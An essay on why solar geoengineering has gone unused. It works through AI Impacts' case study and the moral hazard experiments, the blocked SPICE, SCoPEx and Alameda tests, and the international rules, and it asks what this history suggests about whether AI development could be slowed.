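# Solar geoengineering restraint as a case study for AI slowdown and unilateral action

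## What solar geoengineering is and how AI Impacts explains its non-use

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back to space. The form scientists discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the upper atmosphere. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, trace the idea to the 1960s and note that when scientists first reported to a US president on climate change, in 1965, changing the planet's reflectivity was the only response they considered. No state has ever used solar geoengineering at a scale meant to change the climate.

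That record interests people who study artificial intelligence. In theory, SAI would cost very little compared with the damage it might prevent, yet nobody has used it. If societies can leave such a technology alone for decades, perhaps they could do the same with dangerous forms of AI. But this inference works only if SAI has gone unused because of restraint, which is less obvious than it seems.

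### How the cooling would work

Volcanoes can cool the Earth by putting sulfur into the stratosphere. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines injected about 10 million tonnes of it, and over the following year the Earth's surface was on average about 0.5 °C cooler. The sulfur leaves the volcano as sulfur dioxide gas, which oxidises over about a month and then quickly combines with water to form tiny droplets of sulfuric acid that scatter sunlight. SAI would copy this with a steady supply of sulfur from aircraft, enough to reflect roughly 1% of incoming sunlight. Releasing the sulfur at high altitude makes this economical. According to Parson and Keith, a droplet lasts more than a year and a half at 20 kilometres but only a few days if released at the surface, so the same cooling takes about a hundredth of the sulfur.

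Paul Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, used the Pinatubo eruption to estimate how much sulfur a deliberate programme would need. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of sulfur remained in the stratosphere, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or 0.75 watts per million tonnes. Crutzen wanted to offset 1.4 watts per square metre, his estimate of the extra heating if the world cleaned up sulfur pollution near the ground. That pollution shades the planet, but pollution particles also cause more than 500,000 early deaths a year. Offsetting the heating would require keeping about 1.9 million tonnes of sulfur in the stratosphere. Because the droplets fall out after a year or two, the programme would have to add 1 to 2 million tonnes every year. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would require keeping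 5.3 million tonnes there.

The side effects are harder to estimate. In *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, independent scientists warn of uneven cooling between regions, changes in tropical monsoons, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. SAI also wouldn't prevent carbon dioxide's other effects, such as ocean acidification. Parson and Keith, who favour more research, are less worried about most of these risks. In the model studies they review, a moderate programme balanced between the hemispheres pushes temperature or rainfall further from its pre-industrial state on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface, and prevents roughly 100 heat deaths for every death it causes through air pollution and ultraviolet light. But these results assume that the programme is well run. Cooling one hemisphere much more than the other would move the tropical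 rain belt and cause large climate disruptions.

Unlike most environmental risks, SAI can be dangerous to stop. Crutzen considered it an advantage that the injections could be halted at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its previous state within a few years. The UN board's scientists warn of "termination shock" if the injections end suddenly. Greenhouse gases would have kept accumulating, so the warming the injections had masked would arrive quickly, possibly wiping out thousands of species. Both descriptions are right, but at different stages, because a small programme would be easy to stop in its second year but not after it had masked a degree or more of warming for decades.

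### Heninger's case study

Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (March 2023) argues that restraint explains the record. Heninger is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop and what could alter its course. The work is part of the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others.

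Heninger puts the direct cost of SAI at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, about a thousand times as much. Indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer crops, add perhaps $100 billion a year or less. By these estimates, the benefits to the world far exceed the costs. But no one makes decisions for the whole world, so Heninger considers the individual actors who might decide to use SAI.

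A broad group of countries could share the cost and would get most of the benefit, but would first have to negotiate a very controversial agreement. A single large country would not need one. Some large countries already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on climate policy and expect to gain tens of billions more from it, so Heninger estimates that SAI would bring such a country net benefits on the order of $10 billion a year. Heninger considers large countries the most likely to act. Some coastal cities face flood losses greater than the cost of SAI, but levees and dikes would protect a city for the same money or less. Oil companies have a motive because SAI might reduce the pressure on fossil fuels, and the largest earn $10–25 billion a year. Heninger notes that, to protect their market, they have spent tens of millions a year on climate denial, which would not be enough to fund SAI,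 and in some cases a few billion on green investments, which might be. The gain looks marginal given the risk of a backlash in important markets.

Heninger attributes large countries' non-use of geoengineering to opposition at three successive stages, which are publication, outdoor experiments and deployment. Blocking one stage also blocks those after it. Until 2006, a taboo kept most scientists from publishing on geoengineering. After the taboo broke, opponents stopped the experiments instead. Scientists proposed two outdoor tests of SAI between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, according to Heninger. Climate scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and those reports do not recommend experiments. Funding agencies appear to follow the reports. When a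 project does get funding, environmental groups campaign against it. Without field data, nobody can show that the risks are small, and governments will not deploy geoengineering while its risks are unmeasured.

Heninger finds two more familiar explanations too weak. One is moral hazard, the worry that the prospect of a technical fix weakens efforts to cut emissions. Heninger replies that countries' climate policies are already so far from what a rational actor would choose that nobody can say how SAI would change them. The other is that no international body exists to govern the technology, but large countries often pursue their own interests where international law is unclear.

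Heninger then compares solar geoengineering with AI. The two technologies differ in important ways, but Heninger sees the same basic situation in both: the potential benefits are orders of magnitude above the direct costs, a single actor could do something with global consequences, and governance is unclear or missing. The cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, also seems likely to keep the number of actors small without limiting it to the largest countries. Progress could increase that number for both technologies, though aircraft are not getting cheaper as fast as computers. Heninger draws four lessons from the case: preventing research can prevent deployment, a high-status scientist was able to break a taboo, scientific consensus affects what gets funded, and small groups of advocates can block individual projects. The broader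 claim is that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built.

### The taboo and the essay that broke it

The first link in the chain depends heavily on Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the atmosphere and ozone. In a 2006 essay in *Climatic Change*, he called the world's response to rising emissions "grossly disappointing" and wrote that research on climate engineering "should not be tabooed". He proposed starting with computer models and, if the results allowed, moving on to small tests in the atmosphere. He also repeated that cutting emissions would be far better. Even so, some scientists opposed publication, and the journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay.

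To show the effect, AI Impacts reports that papers on geoengineering rose from one or two a year before 2006 to over 50 a year by 2009. Research clearly grew, but these numbers can make the solar geoengineering field look larger than it was. Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, found 825 papers from 1971 to 2013, of which only 193 dealt with solar geoengineering. Fifty papers a year on solar geoengineering alone would have passed that total in four years, so Heninger's figure probably covers geoengineering more broadly, including schemes to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

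Researchers disagree about whether Crutzen caused the rise. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of reflections on his essay twenty years later, the climate modeller Govindasamy Bala recalled that talking about geoengineering had been taboo and credited Crutzen with changing the field abruptly. The political scientist Ina Möller disagreed, pointing out that the US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department were already organising workshops and reports on the subject by 2003 and 2004. She thought this work probably mattered at least as much as one short essay, and that Crutzen's prize made him an ideal figurehead for a change already under way.

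The older record supports Möller to a degree. The US National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering, and Bala and a colleague published the first climate-model study of it in 2000, so the taboo strongly discouraged research but did not ban it. Lawrence and Crutzen, in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, also describe the earlier research as very limited rather than absent. This undercuts Heninger's second lesson. One prestigious person may have ended the restraint on publishing, or it may already have been weakening because governments had begun to take an interest. The difference matters to anyone hoping for a similar taboo in AI.

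### What it costs, and who would collect

Heninger's range of $1–10 billion holds for a modest programme. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, estimate an average cost of $2.25 billion a year for a fleet that makes about 4,000 flights in its first year and adds 4,000 more each year. Parson and Keith expect that holding temperatures level after 2030 would cost a few billion dollars a year at first and about $10 billion in 2050, if emissions stay moderately low.

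A full degree of cooling would cost more. Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates about $18 billion a year, and is the source of the UN board's $20 billion figure. Crutzen used engineering figures from the early 1990s to estimate $25–50 billion a year for the 1.4 watts per square metre he wanted to offset. Physics World reported that if the planes had to reach 25 kilometres instead of 20, the cheapest design Smith and colleagues later compared would cost about $71 billion a year per degree.

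These higher costs matter little globally, since even $71 billion is small compared with a trillion, but they matter a good deal to the single large country on which Heninger's argument rests. If that country's net gain is around $10 billion a year, raising its costs from $1–10 billion to $18 billion removes most or all of the gain, so the country no longer has a temptation to resist.

The $10 billion figure is uncertain, because Heninger infers it from what governments now spend on climate policy and the return they expect. One could instead start from the damage climate change causes. On Heninger's global figures, a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate losses would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by avoiding them, and the cost of the planes would be very small by comparison.

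Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, recognised the problem within two weeks. Korzekwa, Heninger's colleague, was combining the geoengineering study with two companion studies, on nuclear power and on vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All three technologies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more to society, but Korzekwa could not tell whether the temptation for any actual decision-maker was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion, and called this "the biggest reason for doubt" that the cases show strong resistance at all. The difficulty is inherent to SAI because nobody can confine the cooling to those who paid for it. Whoever sends up the planes bears the whole cost and the blame, while everyone else gets the cooling for free.

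### Three explanations for the same record

Heninger argues that norms blocked research and that the lack of research blocked deployment. There is good evidence for the first claim. Parson and Keith cite an estimate that worldwide funding for solar geoengineering totaled $95 million from 2008 to 2021, and put the scientific part of it at well under 0.1% of spending on climate research. They also report especially strong opposition to outdoor experiments, including ones millions of times too small to affect the climate. Korzekwa thinks the norm reaches well beyond science, and that an oil executive who paid for SAI would look like the villain of a spy film. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. According to Korzekwa, the actors with the most to gain do cite the lack of research, but people often give a respectable reason for not doing something they didn't want to do anyway. Heninger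 names no government that wanted to deploy SAI but held back because it lacked field data.

Perhaps, then, no actor stood to gain enough. SAI would take effect within months or a few years, and the damage from warming is not yet very high, so a government loses little by waiting. For that reason, Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it. Fossil fuel producers have the clearest private motive to promote solar geoengineering, but Parson and Keith have not yet seen them do so, which is also consistent with this explanation. Korzekwa points out that the explanation does not account for how little research there has been. Research costs almost nothing by the standards of climate policy, and a country that might need SAI in 2050 has good reason to find out now whether it works.

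Solar geoengineering may also have gone unused because the technology was not ready. In 2006 Crutzen thought it would need twenty years of intensive international research, and he told a reporter, in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur*, "This will not happen in my lifetime." No suitable aircraft exists, since planes that can fly above 20 kilometres today carry only a few tonnes. Parson and Keith estimate that a fleet able to deliver a full degree of cooling would take one to two decades to develop. Materials are another obstacle. In *Solar geoengineering faces daunting practical and political challenges*, the journalist Clarence Oxford (2025) describes a Columbia University study by Miranda Hack and colleagues, who found that several minerals proposed as substitutes for sulfur are scarce, and that finely ground particles of the more plentiful ones tend to clump together and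 reflect less light.

That last problem does not affect sulfuric acid, however, and Parson and Keith know of no technical barrier to significant cooling with sulfur. Smith and Wagner judged that the aircraft would be neither difficult nor prohibitively expensive to build. So although unreadiness explains non-use in any given year, it does not explain well why non-use has lasted the whole period. The aircraft does not exist because nobody has ordered it, and that must be because of either the norms or the lack of a buyer.

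How useful the case is for thinking about AI depends on which of these explanations is right. By AI Impacts' own definition, only the first describes a resisted temptation. If no country stood to gain from SAI, or no country could have done it, then SAI is a technology that nobody much wanted yet, and its history is weak evidence about whether people can hold back one they do want.

### Who captures the value of AI

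In 2023 Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and pointed to the $10 billion that Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI. That expectation has held up. More than a billion people now use AI, and OpenAI and its competitors sell access by subscription and by usage. They can withhold the paid service from customers who stop paying, whereas a seller of global cooling cannot withhold the cooling from people who don't pay.

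Korzekwa had other doubts about applying the lesson to AI. The norm against geoengineering took hold while the field was tiny, but AI already had a large literature and many people with careers invested in it. Regulators can tell fairly early that someone is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre that is training a new AI model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. A norm that stops most projects is good enough when harm grows with the number of projects, but not if one powerful system could cause a global disaster. Still, the power of social norms was the main thing Korzekwa expected to carry over, provided that building AI in defiance of regulations came to seem as villainous as building an unauthorised reactor.

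Companies have begun trying to sell solar geoengineering. *Startups and Solar Geoengineering* (Clark, 2025) counted nearly $16 million in venture capital for two start-ups, Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, then raised about €50 million in 2025, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a tally by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. Investors evidently expect someone, presumably governments, to pay for cooling one day. So far they have invested well under one percent of what Microsoft put into OpenAI in that single deal.

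## How field experiments were held back

Heninger counts two outdoor tests as blocked. One would have sprayed water from a balloon, and the other would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust. Both were too small to affect the climate, so opponents objected mainly to what the tests might lead to. Moral hazard was a large part of that objection.

### The moral hazard argument

The moral hazard objection is that research makes solar geoengineering look like a realistic option, so voters, companies and governments expect a cheap remedy later and feel less need to cut emissions now. More carbon dioxide then accumulates, and the world needs more cooling and faces a worse shock if the cooling ever stops. If this is right, research can do harm even if nobody deploys the technology, and showing that an experiment is safe does not answer the objection. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah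 and Dove, 2025), a history of attempts to govern the field, calls moral hazard a primary reason for the old taboo on research.

The weak point of the moral hazard argument is the claim that people would cut emissions less if they knew about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Merk and colleagues (2016) tested this directly on ordinary citizens in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They gave German internet users €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide each. Everyone read a text about climate change. One group also read about SAI, and another read extra material about future warming, in case reading more was enough to change behaviour. If the moral hazard argument were right, the people who learned about SAI should have bought fewer offsets. They bought 4.6 on average, compared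 with 4.0 in the group that read only the basic text and 4.2 in the group that read the extra material.

Those differences could be due to chance. They became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for things like education and a sense of moral obligation. The researchers had measured some of these attitudes after people read the texts, which makes the adjustment less trustworthy. They also excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for rushing. So the evidence that hearing about SAI makes people do more is weak, but there was no sign that it makes them do less, even among those who thought SAI would work.

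Larger American studies had similar results. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) let 2,284 people donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, and recorded whether they clicked on climate petitions or supported a carbon tax. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect, and the statistical tests supported there being no large effect. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), a survey experiment with 2,509 US residents, found no drop in average support for cutting emissions and concluded that moral hazard should not discourage research.

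The political scientist Olaf Corry called that conclusion "a huge leap", because it assumes that public opinion determines how fast countries cut emissions. Corry has a point, since Merk and colleagues say that their results do not cover policymakers or interest groups. Presentation also matters. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* mentions a study in which people did lose interest in cutting emissions when told that solar geoengineering was a great solution that needed little else. Most of the experiments used balanced descriptions, but a company selling cooling might not.

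*Mirage on the horizon* (Acemoglu and Rafey, 2023) shows how the problem could arise among firms and governments even if nobody is fooled. In its model, energy firms decide whether to pay for cleaner technology, and the government sets the carbon tax afterwards. A firm that switches also makes clean technology cheaper for the firms that later replace it, so the government would like to promise a high tax to encourage switching. But once the firms have invested, the government's best choice is a lower tax, equal to the damage done by one more tonne of carbon. Firms foresee this and invest too little.

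Now suppose solar geoengineering makes each tonne less harmful. Firms expect a lower tax, so fewer of them switch and emissions rise. They keep rising until an extra tonne does as much damage as before, because the tax is too low until then to make clean technology worth buying. Total damage can then be greater than it was without geoengineering. For example, suppose damage grows with the square of the carbon in the atmosphere, and geoengineering halves the damage at every level. The amount of carbon must double before an extra tonne is as harmful as it used to be. Doubling the carbon would quadruple the damage without geoengineering, so with geoengineering the damage is twice what it was at the start.

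The result depends on how steeply damage rises. Using published estimates of climate damage, Acemoglu and Rafey find that solar geoengineering would sharply reduce clean investment and leave people worse off, though they describe the calculation as mainly illustrative. They also cite cases of governments breaking their promises, such as Spain's decision to cut the subsidies it had promised solar producers after the cost of solar power unexpectedly fell.

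But the model assumes a government that taxes carbon according to the harm it does. Few governments come close to this, and one that barely taxes carbon has little tax to cut. Heninger discounts moral hazard for much the same reason. In the model, the damage comes from a working technology that firms expect someone to use, so a small balloon test matters only if it changes their expectations. Acemoglu and Rafey suggest a credible commitment to future carbon taxes, which is a very different remedy from a ban on experiments.

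### Principles that nobody could enforce

Scientists who wanted to do research tried to answer their critics by proposing rules for it. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on geoengineering, and a group of academics then drew up the five Oxford Principles for a House of Commons committee. The principles were that governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good, that the public should take part in decisions about it, that researchers should disclose their work and publish the results openly, that independent experts should assess the impacts, and that rules for governing the technology should exist before anyone deploys it.

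In March 2010 researchers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. As Jinnah and Dove summarise it, the conference report also had five recommendations:

- promote the collective benefit of humankind;
- create new ways to oversee large-scale research;
- do research openly and cooperatively, with broad international support;
- commission repeated independent assessments of progress;
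- consult the public about research and how to oversee it.

Neither list was legally binding, and no official body could hear a complaint against a scientist who ignored them. The Oxford Principles also ask for public participation without saying how much is enough or what should happen if the public says no. Jinnah and Dove nevertheless find the Oxford Principles repeated in nearly every later expert assessment. Such demands made a practical difference only when someone who controlled an experiment's funding or site adopted them, which happened almost immediately in Britain.

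### SPICE

In 2010 the UK's research councils funded Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, or SPICE. Part of the project was to find out whether a tethered balloon could hold up a hose for pumping particles into the stratosphere. The team planned a scaled-down test of the balloon and hose, which would spray a small amount of water from one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk.

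The councils would not release the money for the flight until an independent panel had advised them. Jinnah and Dove describe this "stage gate" as the first deliberate attempt to govern an outdoor solar geoengineering experiment. Several academics and an NGO representative sat on the panel, which judged the team on five criteria. The two safety criteria required the team to manage risks and comply with regulations. The other three required it to explain the project clearly to the public, to anticipate how others might use the technology and what the effects might be, and to engage with the public and interested groups.

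The safety criteria were easier to meet than the others because the test would use water. In September 2011 the councils postponed the flight so that the team could do more public engagement. Hands Off Mother Earth, a coalition of NGOs, was already campaigning against it. A patent application for a similar delivery system then caused conflict because one of the applicants was on the research team and might profit from the results. In May 2012 the project's leader, the Bristol volcanologist Matthew Watson, cancelled the test.

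People still argue about why the balloon flight was cancelled. Jinnah and Dove mention the patent along with wider problems of governance and public engagement. Technical trouble does not seem to have been decisive. Campaigners made the delay more uncomfortable, but they had no power to stop the flight, and the person in charge made the decision to cancel it. Procedure probably mattered most, because without the stage gate the balloon might well have flown in 2011, before the patent became a problem.

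### SCoPEx

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Outdoor Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was designed to release up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. The balloon would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and changed the air around them. Computer models of stratospheric aerosol injection rely on assumptions about both. In 2019 Harvard set up an independent committee to advise on whether, and under what conditions, the experiment should go ahead.

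The team planned its first flight for June 2021, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The flight would have tested the equipment and released nothing. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter asking for the flight to be called off. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami, and argued that the technology was too dangerous and would undermine efforts to cut emissions. At the end of March the committee advised Harvard to suspend the flight until it had held discussions in Sweden, and the Swedish company that ran the launch site withdrew.

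SCoPEx never flew. Harvard ended it in March 2024 and, according to Jinnah and Dove, gave both public engagement and technical problems as reasons. The opponents were decisive in Sweden, though they needed the project's advisory committee. The Saami Council had no power to close the launch site or overrule Harvard, but Harvard had created the committee to take such objections seriously. It is harder to credit the opponents with ending the whole project. Harvard had three years to find another site, so the technical problems probably played some part.

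The committee itself concluded that governing experiments one at a time was "extremely challenging" and that rules should be in place long before researchers finish their plans.

### Alameda, and whether small groups can block projects

In April 2024 the next team, mainly researchers from the University of Washington, began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were testing equipment for marine cloud brightening, which would make low clouds reflect more sunlight. City staff had given permission, but the organisers did not announce the test in advance because they feared that critics would try to stop it. After the *New York Times* reported on it, residents and NGOs complained to the city council, and the secrecy helped their case. Their opposition was decisive in the council's vote to end the experiment.

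Advocates helped end all three projects, which partly supports Heninger's claim that small groups of advocates can block individual projects. But they could not stop any of the projects alone. They had to persuade someone who could, and that person or body had little to lose by giving way. The experiments were cheap and earned nothing, and no government was depending on the results. Scarce funding, which Heninger also cites, does not explain these cases, because all three teams had money. It may explain why so few others proposed a test.

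The method also works only on people who consult others first. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, carried out small releases in Mexico without consulting anyone, so the Mexican government could object only afterwards.

### Britain pays for outdoor tests

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is now trying to get outdoor tests done despite such objections. Its *Exploring Climate Cooling* programme has £56.8 million (roughly $75 million). That is not far below Parson and Keith's figure for worldwide spending on solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2021, although the programme also covers other ways of cooling the climate. The programme supports 22 teams, and five of its projects include outdoor experiments.

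One of these began in January 2026 in Nunavut, in northern Canada. In winter, a team led by the University of Cambridge pumps seawater onto the sea ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice so that more of it might survive the summer. The test area starts at a tenth of a square kilometre and could grow to one square kilometre. Another project continues Australian work on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. Programme director Mark Symes reported in April that the other three teams were still looking for sites (Symes 2026, in *Exploring Climate Cooling*), and ARIA has since named none in Britain. One of these teams plans to electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field in the winter of 2027. Another would spray seawater off the British coast, but not before 2028.

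The remaining project is the only one that concerns the stratosphere. A glider would carry milligrams of mineral dust up in a container, expose the dust to stratospheric conditions for hours or weeks, and bring all of it back. ARIA has therefore made outdoor research on cooling acceptable enough to receive public money, but it has not funded the kind of experiment SCoPEx planned, which would have released particles in the stratosphere and observed the effects.

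ARIA's approval process draws heavily on SPICE. Jack Stilgoe, one of the social scientists whose thinking shaped SPICE's criteria, sits on ARIA's oversight committee. Watson, who cancelled the SPICE flight, now leads an ARIA project that builds drones to study volcanic plumes. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, teams must consult local communities and publish an independent assessment of the environmental and legal issues. The committee then makes a recommendation, but ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA publishes the recommendation and must explain any departure from it.

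The Arctic test shows how ARIA handled Indigenous consent. On 9 December 2025 the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, on condition that ARIA confirm the team had followed the law and respected Indigenous rights. Nine days later ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). Gur was satisfied that the two host communities, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had consented. The national and international Inuit organisations had not yet consented, and Gur asked the programme to build their consent "over time" and to try hard to consult them before the test began, which was only weeks away. Under that approach, an objection from a body like the Saami Council would lead to more talks but would not by itself stop a test that local people had accepted.

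Private funders are also entering the field. On 12 and 13 October 2026, Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), part of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, held a summit in Reykjavik on catastrophic climate risks. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists several private foundations among the sponsors. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that more than 250 participants from six continents attended and that they were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

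The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), an NGO that took part, was uneasy afterward. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes a field with momentum, in which some people want to move faster with fewer constraints, and notes that only a small share of attendees came from the Global South. DSG has an interest in more governance, and its founder sits on ARIA's committee. Still, its account suggests that researchers now argue less about whether to do outdoor research than about how much supervision it needs.

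### Who could say no to an AI experiment

AI raises a similar moral hazard worry. If safety research makes powerful AI look controllable, it may give companies and governments a reason to build it sooner. The climate evidence does not easily apply to AI, because the experiments measured whether citizens bought offsets or backed climate policies, and citizens do not decide how quickly a company trains its next model.

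The effect may also differ in AI. Solar geoengineering does not remove carbon dioxide, whereas some safety research aims to make the AI system itself less dangerous. In Acemoglu and Rafey's terms, that research is closer to clean technology than to geoengineering, and more of it would be welcome. Methods for containing or monitoring a system that remains dangerous are more like SAI. On the other hand, some safety research also improves the product, which geoengineering research does not do for fossil fuels. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. Such research could speed up AI development even if it changed nobody's mind about the risks. The leading AI developers also do much of the safety research themselves, so they gain directly when people find it reassuring.

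The larger difference is who can stop the work. SPICE needed money from public research councils, SCoPEx needed a launch site and its university's approval, and the Alameda team needed a city's permission. Each experiment had a visible site that opponents could object to. Leading AI developers pay for their own research and largely decide for themselves whether to go ahead. A data centre needs planning permission and electricity, but the council that approves the building normally has no say over what the company trains inside it.

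ARIA is the funder of these tests that most resembles an AI developer, because its own chief executive approves the experiments it pays for. But Gur's decisions as chief executive are public, along with the committee's advice, and ARIA's chief executive answers to Parliament. An AI developer's chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors, who lose money if the company holds back.

It may also be harder to stop AI at the experimental stage. Going from a balloon carrying two kilograms of dust to a fleet of aircraft would take years of work and billions of dollars, whereas an AI company may start selling the model from a successful training run a few months later. Even with SAI, people can dispute where research ends and deployment begins. In crisis simulations described in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), people playing governments exploited that disagreement to protect their own countries'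 SAI experiments.

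## International agreements and calls for a ban

No treaty stopped SPICE, SCoPEx or the Alameda test. The closest thing to a global rule on solar geoengineering is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which campaigners call a moratorium although it is not legally binding. Governments' attempts to agree on stricter rules, or even on a neutral report, have mostly failed. American states passed the strictest bans now in force, and belief in a conspiracy theory seems to have been a major reason.

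### The 2010 biodiversity decision

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) is a 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. Nearly every country belongs to it, but the United States never ratified it. In 2010 its members adopted a long decision on climate change, and one sub-paragraph, 8(w), deals with geoengineering. The CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* includes the text of 8(w), and almost every clause narrows the sub-paragraph's effect.

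Paragraph 8 invites governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". The passage on geoengineering is part of that guidance, so a government that considers it and decides not to follow it has broken no commitment. Jinnah and Dove point out that a binding text would have said that parties "shall" do something.

Under the guidance, governments should ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place. A footnote defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or removes carbon from the atmosphere on a large scale, a definition the negotiators meant to use only until they had a better one. The guidance clearly covers an SAI programme large enough to cool the planet, but not an outdoor test too small to affect living things, which probably describes SCoPEx and its two kilograms of dust.

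The decision also exempts small-scale research "in a controlled setting", provided that the researchers need specific data and the environmental impact is assessed beforehand. It does not define a controlled setting. The term covers a laboratory but may not cover a balloon in the open air.

The request applies as long as the world lacks "science based, global, transparent and effective" controls on geoengineering, and until there is an adequate scientific basis for going ahead and proper consideration of the risks. But nobody is responsible for deciding when those conditions are met. In 2012 the members noted that the controls still did not exist and that they had no common view of which institution should provide them. The scientific condition is also awkward, because blocking research keeps the evidence from becoming adequate.

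People call the decision a moratorium because it is structured as a suspension until stated conditions are met. The campaign group ETC Group (2024) uses the word without qualification, but Jinnah and Dove call it inaccurate because the decision is voluntary. The word fits the form of the text well enough, though it can wrongly suggest that governments have accepted a duty.

Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have not acted as if paragraph 8(w) were binding. The secretariat asked them in 2013 and again in 2015 to report what they had done about it, and a 2016 decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, notes that "very few Parties responded". In 2024 the members strengthened the language. The CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) "urges" them to ensure that the earlier decisions are implemented and invites them again to report, but governments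 can still decline to do either.

The members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that they agreed on all the major texts. A draft prepared a year earlier, the CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2025), reaffirmed the old decisions but urged members only to "take into account" what those decisions said on geoengineering, which is milder than the 2024 wording. The secretariat's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists protected areas, invasive species and synthetic biology among the scientific topics decided, but does not name geoengineering. Nothing suggests that the conference made the 2010 guidance binding.

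It is hard to find a project that the CBD decision stopped. Britain is a member, and its public research agency is funding outdoor tests, though these are so small that they most likely don't contradict the decision. Opponents have mainly used the decision as an argument, saying at every later negotiation that governments have already agreed on caution.

### A binding rule that never took effect

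Governments did write a binding rule for the sea. In 2012, an American entrepreneur's team released iron into the water off Haida Gwaii in western Canada. The next year, members of the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste in the ocean, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering.

Under the amendment, a government may not let ships, aircraft or platforms put material into the sea for any activity on its list, unless the list allows permits for that activity. The only activity listed is ocean fertilisation, which means feeding plankton so that they absorb carbon dioxide. A government could permit this only as legitimate scientific research, after assessing the project's scientific merit and its risks to the sea. Members can add other activities, and in 2022 they chose several to examine, including marine cloud brightening. SAI would fall outside the amendment because the particles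 go into the air.

This amendment is much closer to a working moratorium than the CBD decision is. It contains a prohibition, a rule on who grants exceptions, and a test for telling research from deployment. But it takes effect only when two-thirds of the protocol's members, or about three dozen states, have formally accepted it, and even then it binds only those that have. Ten years after its adoption, six had accepted it, including Britain, Germany and Norway, and it is still not in force. The United States is not a party to the protocol either.

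None of the governments that adopted the amendment has repudiated it. Most have just not accepted it yet, probably because few of them have anyone at home who wants to fertilise the ocean. Governments can easily vote for a rule against something that hardly anyone is doing, but they also have little reason to hurry to accept it formally.

### Why governments could not agree to a report

The UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, twice considered a far smaller step. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries proposed an assessment of geoengineering technologies, covering the science, risks and benefits, who was working on the technologies, and what rules applied. They withdrew the proposal before a vote. According to Jinnah and Dove, delegations disagreed about which rules already existed and what precaution required, and many lacked the technical knowledge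 to negotiate.

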